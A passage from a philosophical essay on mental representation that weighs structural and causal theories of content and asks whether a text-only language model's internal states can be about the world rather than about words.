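The third condition excludes targets that merely correlate with the right one. Suppose co-activation matched differences in brightness between places more accurately than it matched distances. Co-activation would still represent distance, because brightness could help explain the rat's success only by correlating with distance.

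There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on models that answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a particular vector to its internal state, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts tended to change "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism must be more complicated, but the model does seem to use the step from country to capital in its processing.

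Shea then considers a new place cell that joins the network of co-activation but doesn't respond to the rat's own location. He argues that it would still stand for a place, because of its connections to the other cells. If he is right, Fodor and Lepore's causal theory cannot cover every state, since this cell stands for a place that has never affected it. But the cell depends on neighbours that have causal links to places, so the example doesn't support a theory based on position in the network alone.

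### Reference from causes, description from structure

Another way to combine causal links with structure is to use causal links to explain what a state refers to, and structure to explain what it attributes to that thing. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, calls the second part predication. He argues that a state can be true or false only if it both refers and predicates, and that error is possible only if what the state attributes to a thing can fail to be true of it. He explains reference by causal history and predication by something like isomorphism. Causation suits reference because a state has one particular history, as a name has one particular bearer. Isomorphism suits predication because many systems share any given structure, as a predicate such as "is red" applies to many things. So the non-uniqueness that troubles theories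 of matching structure is what we should expect if structure works like a predicate.

This gives a neat account of mistakes. Suppose the network goes into *s*₁ on a frosty April day in Oslo. The state refers to that day because that day's weather produced it, and describes it as a winter day because of the place of *s*₁ in the cycle. The description is false. But this account assumes that the place of *s*₁ in the cycle means *winter*. The structure alone determines only that the day falls in the part of some cycle just before the part for *s*₂. The causal link to the April day rules out north, since a day can't be a compass point, but it doesn't determine which quarter of the year *s*₁ stands for. So the description, like the reference, needs some tie to the world.

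In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) also separate referring to a target from identifying its characteristics, but they propose that a system can use structural similarity for both. They add that a system must be able to evaluate its information, for instance by checking whether different sources agree. Some text-recognition software does something similar when it uses the rest of a word to guess an unreadable letter. Such checks can expose errors, but they can't rule out a different target with the same structure. For example, two sources that agree about the seasons would also agree if both were about the compass directions instead.

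Karen Neander's theory of perception gives causes the main role. It treats perceptual states as causally driven analogs, meaning that causes in the world produce the states, and similarities among the states mirror similarities among the causes. Shea explains that for Neander this resemblance supplements a causal theory based on biological function. Shea counts structure as an alternative source of content, and does not restrict it to relations of similarity or distance. Both theories give content to new states that fit into the pattern, which is attractive in cases like David Hume's missing shade of blue. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue except one, and a state arises in her that lies between the states for the two neighbouring shades. It is natural to say that this state represents the missing shade, although that shade has never caused any state in her.

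### Maps and gauges

Whether structure can do anything that causal links cannot depends partly on whether maps differ in kind from gauges. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that structural representations differ from indicators, which work by detecting things. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the difference is only one of degree. One might accept their reply because a fuel gauge also has structure. The order of its needle positions mirrors the order of fuel levels in the tank. A map drawn from a survey also correlates with the land, as a gauge does with the fuel level.

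Shea looks instead at what the system uses. His test case is depth perception. When a person looks at something close, her eyes turn inwards. Suppose one firing rate represents the angle of the left eye and another the angle of the right eye. The difference between the two rates then correlates with the object's distance, and the brain can use this difference to guide the hand. Here the brain uses a relation between two representations, but that relation represents the object's distance, not a relation between the eyes, so it is simply another indicator. With place cells, by contrast, the relation between two cells represents a relation between the places those cells stand for.

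He also argues that a structure could be useful without carrying any information about its target. Neural activity can organise itself into repeating cycles. By chance, a cycle with ten steps might match the ten main stages of a perennial plant's life. If the brain began using the time between steps to work out the time between stages, the cycle would represent the plant's life, even though plants had no part in producing it. This case is hypothetical, but it is difficult for anyone who thinks structural representations are only complicated indicators.

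This is also awkward for the idea that causal history fixes targets, because no causal link runs from the plant to the cycle's shape. The history of using the cycle successfully connects them, so for Shea the relevant history includes what a system has done with its states as well as what produced them.

### One anchor

An *anchor* is an internal state that gets its target from a causal or informational link rather than from its place in the structure. The question is how many anchors are needed before structure can determine the targets of the other states.

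Suppose that the four-state cycle arises in a network by chance, as in Shea's example, and that only *s*₂ then acquires a link to the world: it responds to spring. The other three states occur only when the network runs through its cycle offline, like the place cells of a resting rat. It's tempting to conclude that *s*₃ must be about summer, *s*₄ about autumn and *s*₁ about winter. But there is a rival that keeps the anchor:

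| Internal state | Seasons | Composite rival |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | winter | north |
| *s*₂ (anchor) | spring | spring |
| *s*₃ | summer | south |
| *s*₄ | autumn | west |

To make the composite fit, we say that each member "leads to" the next one clockwise on the compass, with spring taking the place of east. So spring leads to south, south to west, west to north, and north to spring. These are the only pairs in the relation, and they match the steps from *s*₂ to *s*₃, *s*₃ to *s*₄, *s*₄ to *s*₁ and *s*₁ to *s*₂, so the composite is isomorphic to the cycle. The anchor rules out the four compass points, because spring is not one of them, but it doesn't rule out a set made up of spring and three compass points. By Newman's argument, any three other things could replace those compass points.

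One anchor achieves a good deal more if something else limits the candidates. Suppose we already know that the four states are about the four seasons, one each. The number of ways to pair them then depends on which relation the cycle has to preserve:

| Anchors | Any relation among the seasons | "Is next to" | "Comes after" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| *s*₂ to spring | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| *s*₂ to spring, *s*₄ to autumn | 2 | 2 | 1 |
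| *s*₂ to spring, *s*₃ to summer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the steps of the cycle have to match "comes after", a single anchor fixes which season each element stands for. If they only have to match "is next to", the cycle could still run forwards or backwards from spring. Anchoring *s*₃ to summer settles the direction, but anchoring *s*₄ to autumn doesn't, because autumn is opposite spring and stays where it is when the order is reversed.

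Ordinary maps work in the same way. Shea gives the example of a map with a scale, an arrow for north and only one label, for London. Each unlabelled point still refers to a particular location. One label is enough because distance on paper stands for distance on the ground by convention, and the scale and arrow fix the rest. Without the scale and arrow, we would need two labels, and would also have to assume that the map is not a mirror image. If we didn't know that the map was about distances, the other points could stand for almost anything, even with London labelled.

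### Four anchors

Causal links between all four states and their seasons rule out every composite rival, but they also select the target without any help from structure. The states would be about the four seasons even if the network ran through them in a random order.

Shea points out that a matching structure is always available. Even if we decide in advance which state goes with which thing, any relation among the things has a corresponding relation among the states. His example is vervet monkeys, which have one alarm call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation among the calls that mirrors this order, but the monkeys respond to each call on its own and make no use of the relation, so the calls don't represent height.

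Robert Cummins's example of a toy car illustrates the contrast between few and many anchors. A pin moves along a slit in a card as the car moves forward, and the slit's bends steer the wheels. If the slit matches the bends of a track, the car gets round the track without touching the sides. Shea adds a mechanism that sets the pin to match the car's starting position. After that, the car registers only how far it has travelled, and relies on the card's layout to put the pin in the right place. But if sensors detected the car's location at every moment and moved the pin accordingly, the car would no longer be using the match between the card's layout and the track to determine its location.

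This is Fodor and Lepore's question again, and here it can be answered for some cases. Structure helps determine what a system's internal states are about when the system has causal links to only some of the things it deals with. The more of those things it has causal links to, the less is left for structure to determine.

### Which relations count

One reply to the composite rival is that only natural relations should count. "Comes after" is a natural relation among seasons, whereas "leads to" was made up for the example. This reply has some force, and causal links can support it. Summer follows spring because of the Earth's orbit, but nothing makes south follow spring. A relation that explains how things in the world change is a better candidate for what the cycle mirrors than one we made up from a list.

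However, naturalness alone doesn't settle the matter. "The season before" is as natural as "the season after", so the cycle could still run backwards from spring. It is also hard to say what makes a relation natural. Nelson Goodman showed this with the made-up colour word "grue", which Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, define as applying to green things observed before 2050 and to blue things not observed before then. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions two colours and a date. But if we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", defining "green" takes both words and a date. Whether a relation looks artificial can likewise depend on which relations we start with.

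Shea thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides would exclude too much. He instead uses the conditions that applied to place cells, so a relation in the world counts if it matters to the system's tasks. A composite of spring and three compass points would matter to hardly any task. He accepts that some indeterminacy remains. For example, place cells might represent absolute distances or only relative ones, and if both explain the rat's success equally well, there is no fact about which they represent.

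The other reply is that even with four anchors, structure contributes something besides reference, because it represents how the seasons are related. Suppose two networks both have all four anchors, but one goes through winter, spring, summer and autumn in that order, and the other goes through winter, summer, spring and autumn. Both could identify the current season correctly. But the second network would fail if it had to predict the next season, for example to order seeds for a greenhouse. Its mistake is about the order of the seasons, and no list of links between states and seasons could contain such a mistake.

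I take this to be the stronger reply, but it depends on the first.

If the steps between states could represent any relation, the second network would not be mistaken, because there is a relation on which winter leads to summer, summer to spring, spring to autumn and autumn to winter. So the relation, like the states, needs a tie to the world, which causal history could supply. In the Oslo network, *s*₂ follows *s*₁ because spring readings followed winter readings during training, so the history of the inputs bears on what the steps represent as well as what the states represent.

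Hilary Putnam raised a general worry about causal answers. The words "causal link" are themselves part of a theory, so someone could reinterpret them like any others. The usual reply is that the causal link itself constrains what a state is about, not our description of the link. The thermometer's connection to the weather in Oslo stays the same however anyone interprets the word "connection".

### Patterns "caused in the right way"

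A recent proposal by Ramidi and Scharp does not rely on anchors for individual states. They review evidence that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings arrive at similar geometries, and they trace this to a shared cause. Mountains, trails and camping occur together in people's experience, so the words for them occur together in what people write, and the pixels in photographs show similar patterns. They suggest that the right co-occurrence patterns, "caused in the right way", are enough to ground the output of language models, that is, to connect it to the world so that it has meaning. On their account, causation and isomorphism are two separate links between the world and a network's vectors, and the isomorphism is indirect and partial.

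Because the causal link here belongs to the pattern as a whole, it can rule out the composite rival. Spring, south, west and north don't follow one another in anyone's experience, so no such pattern could have shaped the network. The link doesn't by itself settle which state stands for which season, since any state in a cycle that the seasons produced could still stand for spring. But most real patterns are less symmetrical than a cycle of four, and a rich enough pattern may have only one good way to pair states with what they stand for.

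Aho and colleagues gave a program a small set of links between words and images, then showed it two new words and two new images. The program chose the pairing that best matched the similarities among the words to the similarities among the images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 links and about 90 per cent with 83, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Schnaus and colleagues used no links, and their method sorted images into ten categories with 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. These results suggest that a small number of links can make matching fairly accurate, and that structure alone can do better than chance. But the researchers chose the candidates in advance, so the programs never had to exclude a composite.

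The proposal's weak point is the phrase "in the right way". Ramidi and Scharp admit that they don't have the space to defend a detailed solution. They also note that "dragon" has nearly the same place in English and Portuguese, close to the words for serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons. They accept that some parts of a system of representations need not be about anything in the world. But "dog" and "dragon" both belong to the pattern, so the causes of the pattern as a whole don't show which of its parts are about something in the world.

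Other work from the same year also suggests that the right causes are not enough to fix what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a representation's function depends on both its causal origin and the subsystems that use it, a view close to Shea's. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses vector grounding, whose defenders agree that reference doesn't require direct causal contact with the world. But they deny that relations between words are sufficient, because these leave open how any word connects to something that is not a word.

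Ramidi and Scharp's treatment of Bender and Koller's octopus seems to support this. They imagine that the octopus has a camera and knows what its images are of. It could then look for a transformation that aligns the geometry of its images with that of the islanders' words. With that transformation, it could produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen a coconut. Here the camera provides the anchors, and structure extends them to new cases. Without the camera, the octopus has only the messages, and its only causal link to coconuts is through what the islanders wrote about them.

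## Text as a channel between the world and a network

A text-only model is in much the same position as the octopus without a camera. For causal history to settle what the model's internal states are about, the text people write must carry information about coconuts, and that information must favour coconuts over the word "coconut" as the subject of those states.

### The claim that nothing gets through

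Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used the octopus to argue that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. However intelligent the octopus is, nothing in its experience pairs the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. The castaway who gets its replies may find them sensible, but only because she reads them as English.

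Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990 by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away, for example if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story in a way that the castaways might never notice the switch. This is fair to Bender and Koller, because their argument about what the messages mean never depended on the octopus giving bad answers.

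As a claim about information, however, the argument is too strong. If the castaways mention rain more often on wet days, the frequency of the rain signal reduces uncertainty about the weather, whether or not the octopus knows it. The messages therefore share some mutual information with the islands. The claim that nothing about the world gets through is defensible only if it means information in Dretske's strict sense, or if it means that what gets through does not make the octopus's states *about* the islands.

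### From things to internal states

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the chain as a series of mappings. Human-written content is turned into tokens, which form a dataset, and training on the dataset produces a model with particular connection strengths. In their diagram, an arrow for experience links people to the world, but no such arrow starts from the model. They note that errors can enter at every step, including when a user words a question ambiguously or misreads the answer.

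Some information about the world is lost before anyone writes. Someone walking through Oslo in January notices the cold and the dark but not the air pressure, and she writes down only what she thinks is worth telling. Coelho Mollo and Millière nonetheless think that much of the world's structure survives, because the patterns in language reflect how people sort things and which features matter to them. Some of that structure is in the order of words and sentences. Writers tend to report events in the order in which they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to mention near things before far ones, as in "here and there". Linguists call this *diagrammatic iconicity*. If stories about a year usually mention winter before spring, that order could help determine the direction of the seasons by favouring "the season after" over "the season before".

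Turning the writing into a dataset loses more information. "It is snowing" is informative if you know when and where it was written, but without a date or place, you can learn almost nothing from it about the weather on any particular day. A large collection of such sentences can still show that snow goes with winter, so the dataset preserves regularities better than particular facts. Training then keeps the regularities that help predict the next token.

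In the Oslo network, *s*₁ occurs because of today's weather, whereas in a text-only model the state for winter occurs because the word "winter" is in the prompt. The model responds to that word as it does because of text that people wrote earlier, so any causal link to real winters runs through that text. The link may also be getting longer. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) observes that text written by models now enters the training data of later models, so some of the text in the chain no longer starts with a person noticing something.

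### When words and things come apart

The word "winter" carries the information that it is winter, in the strict sense, only if people never write it at other times. A single careless writer can break this condition, but most of the exceptions aren't careless. People write "winter" in July when they book ski trips, and they write it in novels, in histories of the retreat from Moscow, and in sentences that begin "If winter comes early".

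Dretske could set aside a weak spring in a voltmeter as a failure of the channel conditions. The same approach doesn't work for language, because novels and holiday plans are ordinary uses of words, and giving them a probability of zero would ignore a large part of what people write.

Williams raises this difficulty in reply to a reviewer, who suggested that a model's internal states might be linked to coconuts indirectly, by correlating with the word "coconut", which might in turn correlate with the presence of a coconut near the speaker. Williams answers that words are often "radically decoupled" from the things they refer to, because people talk about what is absent, past, future, possible, false, abstract or fictional. He calls this a significant hurdle but doesn't discuss it further.

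The size of the hurdle depends on how much correlation remains between text and the world. Suppose that half of all uses of a season word name the season at the time of writing, and the other half are spread evenly over the four seasons. The word then names the current season with probability 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and each of the other three with probability 0.125. Reading the word reduces uncertainty about the current season from 2 bits to about 1.55, so it provides only about 0.45 bits of information.

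The season at the time of writing may also be the wrong thing to measure. When someone writes in a memoir about the winter of 1944, the relevant season is that winter, which did affect the writer. Season words probably match the season of the event described much more closely than the season at the time of writing. But to find the event described, we need to know what the writer's words mean. This would make a theory of where meaning originally comes from circular, but not an account of how a model could get its targets from people who already have theirs. Fiction would still be a problem, because there is no event to match.

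Honest mistakes matter less when there are more writers. If three writers report the same season independently, and each is right nine times out of ten, at least two of them are right about 97 per cent of the time. Mistakes that writers copy from one another do not cancel out this way.

### Why the word beats the season

Even when writers try to name only the current season, a model's internal state can carry more information about their words than about the season. Suppose every letter in a collection contains one season word, which, like the Oslo sensor readings, is right with probability 0.9, with errors spread evenly over the other three seasons. If the state copies that word exactly, it carries 2 bits about the word and 1.37 bits about the season, the same figures as for the sensor readings in the Oslo network.

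This is an instance of a general result, the *data processing inequality*. If a source affects a later link only through an earlier one, the later link cannot carry more information about the source than the earlier one does. Let *W* be the season, *T* the word and *S* the internal state. Since the season affects the state only through the word, someone who knows the word learns nothing more about the state by learning the season. It follows that

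*I*(*S*; *T*) = *I*(*S*; *W*) + *I*(*S*; *T* | *W*),

where the last term is the information that the state and the word still share once we know the season. This term can't be negative, so the state carries at least as much information about the word as about the season. In the example the term is 0.63 bits, which is the state's record of the writers' mistakes.

Extra noise in the state doesn't change which it carries more information about, the word or the season. Suppose the state matches the word only nine times out of ten, with its errors also spread evenly. Its information about the word falls to 1.37 bits. It matches the season with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.033 ≈ 0.81, so it carries only about 1.01 bits about the season.

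The comparison that ruled out the ship's heading therefore also rules out the season and favours the word. Anyone who uses the measure to reject compass points needs a reason not to apply it to words.

Usher's theory ran into the same problem with the sensor readings, and it arises for perception too. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content*, Garson asks why a perceptual state is about a snake and not about the snake-shaped impression on the retina. The proximal answer, that the state is about the impression, looks a little implausible for animals, since the snake is what can bite them. The corresponding answer for a text-only model, that its states are about words, is a serious candidate because next-token training corrects the model only about words.

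### Many wordings for one season

Dretske proposed a solution in 1986. Suppose an animal can detect the same thing by its shape, its smell or its sound, and all three routes lead to one internal state. That state then indicates the thing itself, the common source of all three, rather than the shape, the smell or the sound, because each of these is often absent when the state occurs.

We can try this on the letters. Suppose half the writers use English and half Norwegian, and the internal state *s*₁ occurs whether the letter has "winter" or "vinter". As before, a letter names the right season nine times out of ten. We can then ask how much the states tell us about the answers to some yes-or-no questions:

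| Question | Information carried by the states |
|---|---|
| Does the letter contain the English word "winter"? | 0.29 bits |
| Is it winter? | 0.54 bits |
| Does the letter contain "winter" or "vinter"? | 0.81 bits |

Dretske's idea rules out either word alone as what the states are about. The states carry more information about winter than about the English word, because *s*₁ leaves open which language the writer used. But they carry even more information about whether one word or the other was used, so that disjunction remains a proximal rival to winter.

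Dretske's answer was that a learner can keep acquiring new routes, so there is no fixed list of alternatives for its state to indicate. This fits an animal better than it fits a model whose connections no longer change. Such a model accepts passages only up to some maximum length, so the list of passages that produce *s*₁ is finite, though enormous. Someone who thinks *s*₁ is about the season could reply that this list is useless as an explanation, because "vinter" and "the months when the fjord freezes" have nothing in common as strings of letters and are united by people's use of both for winter. But they also tend to occur near the same other words, such as "snow" and "ski", and this similarity unites them just as well as the season does.

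In a related proposal, which Garson discusses, Peter Schulte holds that a perceptual state has a distal content only if a *constancy mechanism* produces it and two other conditions are met. Such a mechanism gives a stable response to one object although the stimulation varies, as when a person seems to stay the same size while walking away. Garson raises three objections and regards a core part of the proposal as a restrictive version of Dretske's solution from 1986. Schulte's proposal was meant for the senses, but a model that gives the same response to many paraphrases has something like constancy. The same question then arises of whether the constancy is about the season or about a pattern of use.

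Pictures would be better evidence than paraphrases, because pixels have no neighbouring words. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, who compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. They could learn accurate linear mappings from the internal space of one kind of network to that of the other, and larger models matched better. According to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), a single word in the prompt, asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear", can also move the similarities among its internal states closer to those in networks trained on images or on sound. The researchers measured this match by checking whether items that are close neighbours in one network are also close neighbours in the other.

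Some of this agreement may be less impressive than it looks. Dalla Riva cites Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the overall match between networks is a by-product of their scale, while the match between local neighbourhoods holds up. The local match still fits the shared cause that Ramidi and Scharp propose. But Dretske's argument requires one state that different routes can reach, and in these studies the text-only model receives only words while the pictures go to another network. The two networks share a structure, but the original problem was that shared structure leaves the target open.

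### Hearing about the world

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that understanding speech is a way of perceiving the world. Someone indoors can find out that it is raining by hearing drops on the roof or by hearing a friend say so. In both cases she learns about the rain, even though only sound waves reach her ears.

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, makes a similar case for language models. Light, pressure waves and airborne chemicals are sources of perceptual signal for agents that are suitably receptive to them. Yetman argues that human-written text carries enough information about the world to be such a source, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. Yetman concludes that a system can ground its symbols without senses such as sight or hearing. The argument doesn't show that the models perceive anything, and Yetman doesn't claim that it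 does.

Yetman and Millikan give a good reason not to dismiss text merely because it comes between the model and the world, since light comes between people and snakes too. But the data processing inequality applies to light as much as to text. If a person's visual state is about the snake, something besides the amount of information must make it so, and we would have to find the same thing in the model. Yetman's phrase "appropriately receptive" could cover many different conditions here. Also, the sound of rain on the roof depends on the rain whatever anyone believes, whereas a friend's report of rain depends on what she believes and wants to say.

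Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to people who learn from testimony. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others, many of whom had also only heard or read about it. On this view, a language model is one more link in the chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that relying on people in this way is different from having a meaning only because people read one into the output. If the model's states came to be about things through this chain, they would still be about those things even if nobody read what the model wrote.

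This seems right, so borrowed content need not be fake. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because a person who reads about uranium already has contact with metals, rocks and heavy things, and can place uranium among them. In terms of the map with one label, her thought of uranium is an unlabelled point, but she has seen London. A text-only model has no such contact, since everything it has comes from testimony. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence is "a substantial difference from the biological case".

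Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks the difference between learning from encounters and learning from text is decisive. A child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, and the word attaches to what those encounters left behind. A language model learns only from words, so its relation to cats is "inherited ancestry", in contrast to the close coupling between an animal and what it deals with. This explains how a child's first words get their meaning, but it is less clear what it implies about "uranium", since most adults never encounter uranium either. If their word is connected to uranium through other words, Cojocariu has to explain why such connections can extend what a person's words are about but contribute nothing in a model's case.

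People born blind are an intermediate case because they depend completely on testimony for how things look. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that their knowledge of what animals look like, acquired through language, agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. So testimony can convey a lot about a domain the learner has never perceived, but it conveys some parts better than others. Because people born blind also have touch and hearing, they show what testimony adds to other anchors, not what it achieves alone.

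### Ways the world could be that no text can tell apart

Dalla Riva has worked out exactly which differences in the world next-token training can preserve. The analysis starts with a finite set of *world states*, or ways things might be. Each world state determines a probability for every possible next token after every possible stretch of text. Two world states are *linguistically equivalent* if they determine the same probabilities. For example, two world states that differ only in the position of a pebble that nobody will ever mention are linguistically equivalent, although a creature with eyes might be able to tell them apart.

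Suppose a model sorts world states into groups and predicts the next token from the group alone. Dalla Riva proves that the lowest loss it can achieve has two parts. One is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the model knew the world state. The other is a penalty for grouping world states that lead to different text.

Suppose winter and summer are equally likely, and the text so far is "Outside it is". In winter the next word is "cold" with probability 0.9 and "warm" with probability 0.1, and in summer these probabilities are reversed. A model that distinguishes the seasons has an average loss of 0.47 bits on this word. If a model merges them, it can at best give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit, so the penalty for merging them is 0.53 bits. If only one context in a hundred depends on the season in this way, the average penalty across all contexts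 is about 0.005 bits.

The penalty is zero exactly when every group contains only world states that the training text doesn't distinguish. The simplest model with no penalty therefore keeps every distinction that the training text supports and drops the rest. Dalla Riva concludes that pressure towards simplicity first removes the distinctions that add the smallest penalties when dropped. A model can also be optimal for its training text and still fail on later text that depends on finer distinctions.

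These results apply to an ideal predictor, and Dalla Riva is clear that they don't show what ordinary training will find. The accompanying experiments used very small models on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages, and the calculated losses matched the theorem. But the "world states" were the languages the texts were written in, so the experiments check the mathematics and don't test whether a model keeps track of anything beyond text.

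The theory gives a reason to expect text-only training to keep winter and summer apart, since the difference affects what people write. But it does not determine which feature of a world state the model's group is about. Winter in Oslo and summer in Sydney are rival targets that belong to the same world states, so no grouping of world states will separate the two.

Suppose next that two communities exchange the same messages, but one uses them for seasons and the other for directions. This difference doesn't appear in the text, and training does nothing to preserve it. The case is like that of the thermometer and the compass, with writers in place of sensors. A causal theorist can still hold that models trained on the two sets of messages have different targets, because the messages had different sources. This is consistent with Dalla Riva's theorem, which concerns what a model can distinguish.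 But the causal theorist has to accept that the difference in target will never affect what the models write.

The theory also implies that perfect next-token prediction can't show whether a model's internal structure is about the world or about text. It defines groups of training-equivalent world states so that they correspond one-to-one with the patterns of next-token probabilities that occur over the training contexts. The two domains are therefore isomorphic, and a model that distinguishes all the groups also distinguishes all the patterns.

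### The case for patterns of talk

According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), the most commonly accepted view is that text-only models cannot connect symbols to the world. On the strongest version of this view, text carries information about the world, but the model's states are about text because they match text most closely and the training signal depends on it.

In an example from Williams, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but still right about what people write.

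This alone is not enough to make the sceptic's case. A traveller who hasn't heard the news will also say "Warsaw", and she has a false belief about Poland rather than a true belief about how people talk. We can call the model's answer a success only if we already assume that its job is to match what people write.

Floridi and colleagues choose a standard between these two. They count an answer as sound if an ideally informed reader could have drawn from human sources everything the user can draw from the answer. "Warsaw" would remain sound for as long as the sources contained it, even though it had become false. They conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already connected to the world. That reasonably describes why the model is useful. It would count against the model's states having targets in the world only if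 a state could not acquire a target from someone else, and the uranium case suggests that people's states can.

### Whether images change the kind of link

If the trouble is that the model's inputs are only words, richer inputs might remove it. Coelho Mollo and Millière test this with an imaginary implant, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person sees, hears and feels, and every movement she makes. Millions of people have one from birth. Engineers divide the recordings into clips of, for example, five seconds and train a network to predict the next clip from the earlier ones, much as a language model is trained to predict the next token. The trained network, the *S-model*, could generate streams that nobody could tell from real ones. It would connect the word "coconut" with the look of a coconut, its weight in the hand and the movements of opening one.

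Yet the S-model has never had direct contact with a coconut. It has only recordings of other people's encounters, just as a language model has only what people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the two have the same kind of access to the world, but their data contain different amounts of information about it. They also use the case to separate linking a word to sensory states from determining what the word is about, which Harnad's discussion conflated. Such a link connects one internal state to others but leaves open what any of them are about.

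The season example gives the same result. Suppose a network sorts photographs of a street in Oslo into four types, and the type matches the season with probability 0.99. If the errors are spread evenly, a state that copies the type carries about 1.90 bits about the season, compared with 1.37 for the letters. The state still carries more information about the near link, the type of photograph, at 2 bits, but the gap shrinks from 0.63 bits to 0.10.

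Still, images differ from text in a way that the number of bits doesn't capture. A photograph of a snowy street depends on the snow whatever the photographer believes, whereas a letter about the street depends on what its writer believes or makes up. Williams's difficulty about absent and fictional things is therefore less severe for photographs, although people stage and edit them too. Images connect a network to the world more dependably than words do, but this doesn't make the network's state about the street rather than the arrangement of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière insist that a model with pixel inputs still needs the right learning history.

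Their blog post points to systems whose causal history may be different in kind. Developers now train some robot-control models on images, language, body positions and sequences of actions together. Some internal states in these models survive training because they help the robot bring about a result, such as getting a cup onto a shelf. A state that tracked only the pixels would not be good enough if the cup fell.

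## Names, causal chains and borrowed reference

If information determined what a state is about, a text-only model's state for winter should be about the word "winter", not the season. We don't reason this way about people who know of uranium only from reading. The *causal theory of reference* explains how their word "uranium" can refer to the element. It holds that a name refers to the thing at the start of the chain of uses through which the speaker got it, however little she knows about that thing.

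### How a name gets its bearer and keeps it

Saul Kripke set out this view in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), though he called it a picture and not a theory. He was arguing against the theory that a name refers to whatever best fits the description speakers associate with it. Kripke pointed out that speakers often have no description that picks out one person, or have a false one. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, and still ask questions about Feynman. Someone who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein. If the description settled the reference, she would have a true belief about whoever did invent it.

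On Kripke's account, reference begins when someone introduces a name by pointing to its bearer or describing it. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, the friends talk to other people, and the name spreads. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to him even if she has forgotten where she heard the name. Through this *reference borrowing*, she acquires the reference from earlier users without being able to identify the man herself.

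A causal link to earlier uses is not enough to fix what a name refers to. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name has a history that leads back to the emperor, but he refers to the aardvark. He therefore adds that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. She doesn't need to know who the name refers to.

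Borrowed reference gives a reason to prefer the far end of a causal chain, and the informational theories had no such reason. Each use of "Napoleon" depends more closely on the use before it than on Napoleon, so a theory like Usher's would favour the earlier use, as it favoured the sensor readings over the season. But a speaker who borrows the name refers to whatever the earlier use referred to, not to the use itself. The speaker before her did the same, and so on back to the naming. This explanation works only if each link has a reference to pass on, as words do, and it is not obvious that sensor readings have one.

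### Water, elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words for kinds of things in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, which has a different composition from H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about the liquid they call "water" and draw the same inferences from the word. Yet "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids in the word's history on each planet. The case resembles the thermometer and compass networks, which have the same internal structure but different histories.

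Putnam also admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But if he had pointed to an elm and said "This is a beech", he would have said something false, so his word "beech" referred to beeches. He explained this by *deference*, meaning that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever the experts call a beech. What they refer to therefore depends partly on other people alive now.

Suppose that everything a speaker believes about elms she also believes about beeches. The structure of her internal states would then fit the trees just as well if the elms and the beeches changed places, so nothing in her head determines which state goes with which tree. Other people determine this by using the two words for different trees.

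### "Madagascar" and the tiger

In 1973 Gareth Evans objected that reference can change even when everyone intends to preserve it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as earlier speakers had, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, and others followed him. The name now refers to the island, although its causal chain leads back to the mainland.

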